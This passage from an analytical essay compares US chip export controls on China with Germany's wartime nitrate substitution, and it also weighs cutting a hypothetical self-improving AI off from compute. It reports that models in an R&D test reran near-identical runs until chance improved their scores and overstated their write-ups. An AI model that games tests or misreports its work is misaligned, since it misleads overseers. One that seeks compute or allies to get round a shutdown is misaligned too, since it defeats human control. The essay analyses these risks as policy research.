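| 2.83-fold | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 2.1-fold | 3.1 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.35-fold | 7.7 years | 10.7 years |

These are the times needed to match a model that already exists. American developers can also use better algorithms, so a method that everybody knows does not close the gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers eventually catch up through shared progress, but would do so more slowly if leading companies kept their methods secret.

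The price of using AI models is falling faster than either estimate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI reported in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The 13-fold figure isn't a measure of algorithmic progress, because prices can also fall when chips improve or sellers accept lower profits. It also covers only the use of models at a level that somebody has already reached, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of training a better one.

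### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher", and so benefits from the compute used to train the teacher without paying for it. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that the practice had spread from academic research into ordinary industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation allowed the answer to one expensive query to be used repeatedly.

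In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. Adding translations gave them 10,750 examples for training Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. If each example contained 1,000 tokens, a single H100 could have processed them all once in about three hours. But the o1 answers improved a model that Alibaba had already trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which took over a million times as much compute.

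Distillation therefore reduces the computing power needed to give a model some skills, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. It also depends on someone else continuing to build better teacher models, much as Germany's reclaimed rubber depended on old tyres. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a measurement, and both had an interest in the answer.

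### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in the country. Chinese companies have also rented compute in data centres abroad, a practice the November 2026 rule is meant to restrict.

A Chinese customer who uses a smuggled or rented H100 has the original chip, and it works as well as it would for any other customer, so neither smuggling nor renting is substitution. The same was true of the American goods that reached Germany through Denmark.

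### Why a three-month gap is weak evidence

Chinese developers publish many of their best models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Writers often measure how far China is behind by the lag between these and the best closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In an earlier comparison using its own index of capabilities, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by four months on average in 2026.

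The lag between open-weight models and the frontier is longer for some skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

A large difference in compute can produce a lag of only a few months, because the leading models improve so quickly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Combined with a 2.1-fold yearly gain from algorithms, this makes effective compute grow about 8.6-fold a year. At that rate, an otherwise equal developer with a seventh of the compute, roughly China's position relative to America, would be about eleven months behind.

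The observed lag is shorter than that partly because Chinese developers do have advanced chips, many of them from abroad, including the smuggled third. They can also put a large part of their compute into a few training runs, and learn from American models through distillation and from published research. Raschka's comparison may also understate the lag, because it covers only publicly available models and misses any stronger ones that American companies have not released.

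How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on what companies choose to release as well as what they can build, so the lag does not measure a country's access to chips. Raschka puts the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed ones, although Amazon has no trouble buying advanced chips.

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of the controls is that a benchmark gap compares Chinese models with American ones, rather than with what the Chinese developers would have built if they could have bought chips freely. They might have drawn level or moved ahead, in which case a three-month gap would be a substantial effect. But if they lacked the money to buy many more chips, the effect would be small.

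Other evidence would better answer the question. If Chinese companies paid much more than others to rent the same kind of chip, that would show they were short of it. Records of how they divide their compute would show whether they were taking it away from experiments or customers to train models. Researchers could also compare developers who had large stocks of Nvidia chips with those who had to rely on Huawei, before and after each change in the rules.

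The best direct evidence so far comes from Huawei's production. The company built about half of its 2026 chips around slower memory because it could not get enough HBM, and its suppliers can barely meet its orders. If its foreign memory runs out this year, the effect on Chinese models should be easier to see in 2027 and 2028, unless either government lets in large numbers of foreign chips.

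## Does the German case apply to denying compute?

The objection to denying compute rests on an analogy. Germany lost a vital import, nitrate, and its chemists replaced it. If an inventive adversary today is like Germany and compute is like nitrate, the adversary will replace compute too and the denial will fail.

Germany was able to replace the imports it lost to the blockade for explosives but not for farming. Anyone who uses this case to argue that denying compute would fail therefore has to show that a country cut off from compute could replace it as Germany replaced the imports it needed for nitric acid, and would not run short as Germany did of food.

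The rest of the argument depends on who the adversary is. It could be a state already under export controls, in practice China. It could also be a hypothetical self-improving AI system, meaning one that does the research needed to build better AI, after people decide to cut it off from data centres.

### The Cold War comparison

Writers looking for precedents for chip controls have mostly turned to the Cold War. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) study CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. They conclude that lists of banned goods tend to grow, banned goods still get through, and allies quarrel over enforcement. In 1987, for example, American analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had unusually advanced, quiet propellers. Investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg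 of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery.

CoCom probably caused some delay. The official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy did more to keep the country behind, because it could not spread or make good use of the technology it obtained. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* makes the same argument and describes Soviet organisations competing wastefully over restricted computers.

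In this respect China is closer to wartime Germany, whose firms put new processes to use quickly. Lind and Mastanduno argue that Chinese firms are good at absorbing and improving restricted technology. Their main example is Huawei, which recovered after commentators described it as crippled by American sanctions. They expect the controls to slow China but become less effective over time.

James Lewis, in *H200*, draws a similar lesson from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of computers and chips above a set speed. Buyers could combine chips that fell below the limit, and officials had to keep revising the limit as chips improved. Lewis concludes that controls make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but not by enough to give the United States an advantage. That judgement depends on how much delay counts as an advantage. A delay of two to five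 years would give the United States an enormous lead in AI, where the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months.

### Nitrate is used up, but chips keep working

German industry had to find a replacement for nitrate before stocks ran out at the end of 1915, because every shell fired used some up. By contrast, a chip can keep computing at the same rate until it fails. Even if a tenth of a country's working chips failed each year, 59 percent would still work after five years. Cutting off new supply would therefore leave the country with most of its computing power for years, without a deadline like Germany's.

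A fixed stock is much less useful for keeping up with others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. China has about 10 percent of the compute installed since 2022. If it could not buy or make any more chips while everyone else's stock kept growing at that rate, its share would fall to about 3 percent after a year and 1 percent after two.

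The number of chips needed to train one leading model is also rising. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, estimates that GPT-4 needed about 25,000 in 2023 and that a leading model could need millions by 2030. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is enough to train at least 80 models of GPT-4's size at once, but perhaps not enough to train one of the size experts expect in 2030.

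Because chips last, controls on new supply take years to have their full effect. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that without chip exports the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. The ratio for installed compute is only about seven, and it will rise as the new chips accumulate. But unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 could easily stop that rise, since by the same estimate they could reduce the US advantage in new compute to as little as 1.2 times.

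Durable chips would not help an AI system that uses other people's machines, since cutting it off from a data centre takes away the chips it already uses as well as any future ones. It could not have built up a reserve either, because computing time can't be stored. The results of past computing do last, notably the trained model, but running the model takes more computing time.

### What each adversary would keep

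The blockade left Germany with its coal, its railways, its chemical works and most of its workforce. The plant at Oppau used air and German coke to make ammonia, and the Royal Navy could not cut off either.

China has all of this, and it can still import food, oil and most kinds of machinery, so it doesn't face dozens of shortages at once. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes an all-out Chinese effort to develop chips at home and end dependence on foreign suppliers.

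But the American controls also cover the tools for making the substitute. A brief by ICLE, an American centre for law and economics, cites a finding that restrictions held SMIC's output on the 7-nanometre process it uses for advanced chips to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands originally planned. The nearest German equivalent would have been a ban that kept BASF from getting compressors and steel tubes.

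A replacement can also bring a new dependence. Engelsberg Ideas' *The geopolitics of fertiliser* points out that the Haber-Bosch process freed fertiliser makers from sodium nitrate but came to depend on natural gas, now the usual source of its hydrogen. Germany did not have this problem in 1914 because BASF made its hydrogen from coke. Chinese chip designers are in a weaker position because their best chips still need high-bandwidth memory from abroad.

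An AI system would have none of Germany's assets unless people supplied them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. Developers can use software improvements in further research almost immediately. BASF took eleven months to build Leuna even though it already had a working plant to copy.

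A system without data centres could therefore respond only by needing less compute. If a government or company sided with the system, it would have that ally's factories, but the ally would then be the adversary, and the comparison with China would apply.

### What is past the laboratory stage

All the processes that gave Germany its nitric acid existed before the war, though Haber-Bosch supplied only about 2 percent of the country's nitrogen in 1913. Chinese chips are well past that stage. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* reports that people expect them to provide 30 to 40 percent of China's AI compute in 2026, up from under 10 percent in 2024. Chinese high-bandwidth memory is not yet in volume production, so it is more like BASF's small trial plant of 1911.

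Chinese developers have also found ways to use chips better. Nvidia's H800, which they could buy legally for a time, had limited bandwidth. According to ICLE, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips, so that the others would spend less time waiting for data.

Gregory Allen, an expert witness before a US House committee, rejected some commentators' conclusion that DeepSeek's efficiency proved leading AI no longer needs huge numbers of advanced chips. He saw some merit in the related claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI industry.

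A cut-off AI system would instead need to be able to invent much more efficient methods by itself. Owen and Bye (2026) report an early test of this ability for Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked for a new training method. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

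On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method also slowed training, so with equal training time it achieved 15 percent. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper still did not fully match its results, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

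The AI company Prime Intellect ran a narrower test, in which models tried to cut the number of steps needed to train a small language model from 3,290 towards the human record of 2,600. Some models did far better than others, but every technique that worked resembled a published one. Germany's nitrate shortage similarly led firms to develop known methods quickly but produced few new discoveries.

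These results may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation group METR that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems completed 1 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August.

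### How far research effort can replace compute

A researcher short of compute can choose experiments more carefully or design better ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They report 27 yearly observations, but the years they list add up to 25.

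Their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for its research. The mix then depends on relative prices:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means labour and compute can easily replace each other.

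Another version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. Leading AI models have grown so fast that a test at close to full size costs more every year, even though arithmetic keeps getting cheaper. The number of such tests a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

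The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. If the ratio had stayed constant over time, getting it wrong would not matter, because the error would only change the constant in the equation. But the two estimates for the same company and year differ so much that nobody can be confident the ratio stayed constant.

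The estimate of 2.58 is also insecure because it depends on how the price of compute is calculated. Whitfill and Wu write that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculate that price differently, the estimate falls to 0.89, just below the value of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both co-wrote with others, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive.

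The disagreement is mainly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that people can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, but that such tests may reveal little about what works in much larger models.

BASF had problems of both kinds. Mittasch could test a catalyst on a two-gram sample and use the result in a factory, but Bosch learned what hot hydrogen does to steel only when he built larger tubes and they burst. A developer short of compute could still solve problems that can be studied in small experiments, but might not discover the ones that appear only at larger scale.

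### When the researcher runs on compute

Haber and Bosch could think just as well without imported nitrate, but AI systems that do research cannot run without compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of these AI researchers is the compute available for running them, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and divided by the compute each copy needs. Taking away 90 percent of the compute therefore removes 90 percent of the researchers as well as 90 percent of their experiments.

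The table applies their first model to such a cut, using three of their elasticity estimates and assuming that labour and compute carry equal weight in research.

| Elasticity | Research effort left with human researchers | Research effort left with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 10% |
| 0.89 | 29% | 10% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |

Human researchers can make up for part of a loss of compute unless the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is zero. When AIs do the research, losing compute reduces labour by the same proportion, so labour can't make up for any of the loss, whatever the elasticity.

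Chinese laboratories are somewhere between the two columns and may be moving towards the right-hand one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If Chinese developers come to rely on agents in the same way, a chip shortage will reduce the research work their agents can do as well as the number of experiments they can run.

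*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) has an equation that helps to show how long a cut would delay a self-improving system:

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

A is the efficiency of the algorithms and C is the compute used for research. λ measures how much extra researchers speed up discovery, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and δ is a constant. Because C only multiplies the rate, cutting it makes every stage take longer by the same factor but doesn't change whether progress accelerates. For a 90 percent cut, that factor is 10 if λ is 1, or about 3 if λ is 0.5 because many researchers duplicate one another's work.

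Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI research is fully automated, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This assumes that returns to research stay as high as one study found and that nothing else slows progress. If the equation above applies, a 90 percent cut in compute at the start would lengthen that period to between 5 and 15 years.

The equation doesn't treat experiments separately. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also leaves a full account of compute's roles in research to later work.

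A tenth of the compute might still be a great deal. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Cutting the equivalent of one million researchers to 5,000 would require removing 99.5 percent of the compute. After a smaller cut, the AI systems could still do more research than any human laboratory, unless they lacked compute for experiments.

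AI has probably not reached the point where its own research keeps speeding itself up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the threshold at a 15 percent gain in research productivity for each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The recent gain was about 9 percent a point, even on a generous reading of a survey of Anthropic's staff, though according to the paper it will probably rise.

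### Efficiency gains still to be found

Someone could still discover a way of building AI that needs far less compute, much as Mittasch freed BASF from its need for scarce osmium within months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that by 2026 better algorithms had cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700. The human brain suggests that much more is possible, since it runs on about 20 watts, while a server needs about 1,300 watts for each H100 chip. But brains and chips work very differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether existing hardware can reach such efficiency, or how soon.

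An AI researcher that discovered better algorithms could also run more copies of itself on the same chips, whereas a better catalyst did not give BASF more chemists.

How much this weakens the case for denial depends on the aim. A new method that both sides know does little harm if the aim is to stay ahead, but if the aim is to keep an adversary below a fixed level of capability, every gain in efficiency lowers the compute the adversary needs. At a gain of 2.1-fold a year, one of the lower estimates, a developer with a hundredth of the compute needed today would have enough in about six years. Lind and Mastanduno make a related point about the Soviet Union, which remained a serious military threat even though its technology lagged behind America's from the 1970s.

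### Controls that help a rival industry

Denial can also push a country to build the industry that eventually makes the denial useless. Lewis argues that the American rules of the 1990s gave China more reason to build its own chip industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a related argument when he lobbied President Trump to allow sales of the H20, a weaker chip made to comply with earlier limits. According to Phenomenal World (2025), he said America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none of them.

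The German evidence is mixed. Chile's nitrate producers lost their German customers for good, but suppliers of copper and natural rubber, whose wartime substitutes were more expensive or worse, got theirs back. Huawei's chips still do much less arithmetic per dollar than Nvidia's, so many Chinese companies would probably go back to Nvidia if the American and Chinese governments let them. They might not if Huawei catches up on price and software while the controls last.

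The commercial risk also falls on different companies. When Britain blockaded Germany, Chilean nitrate producers lost their German customers, whereas the United States is restricting its own companies' sales.

This objection is weaker if China would have built the industry anyway. BASF had planned to enlarge Oppau before the war, and China was subsidising chipmakers well before the controls of October 2022. Of the two main kinds of control, a ban on finished chips gives Chinese manufacturers a protected home market, but a ban on chipmaking tools limits how much they can produce for it. The Allied blockade gave BASF a protected market but could not stop it from building converters.
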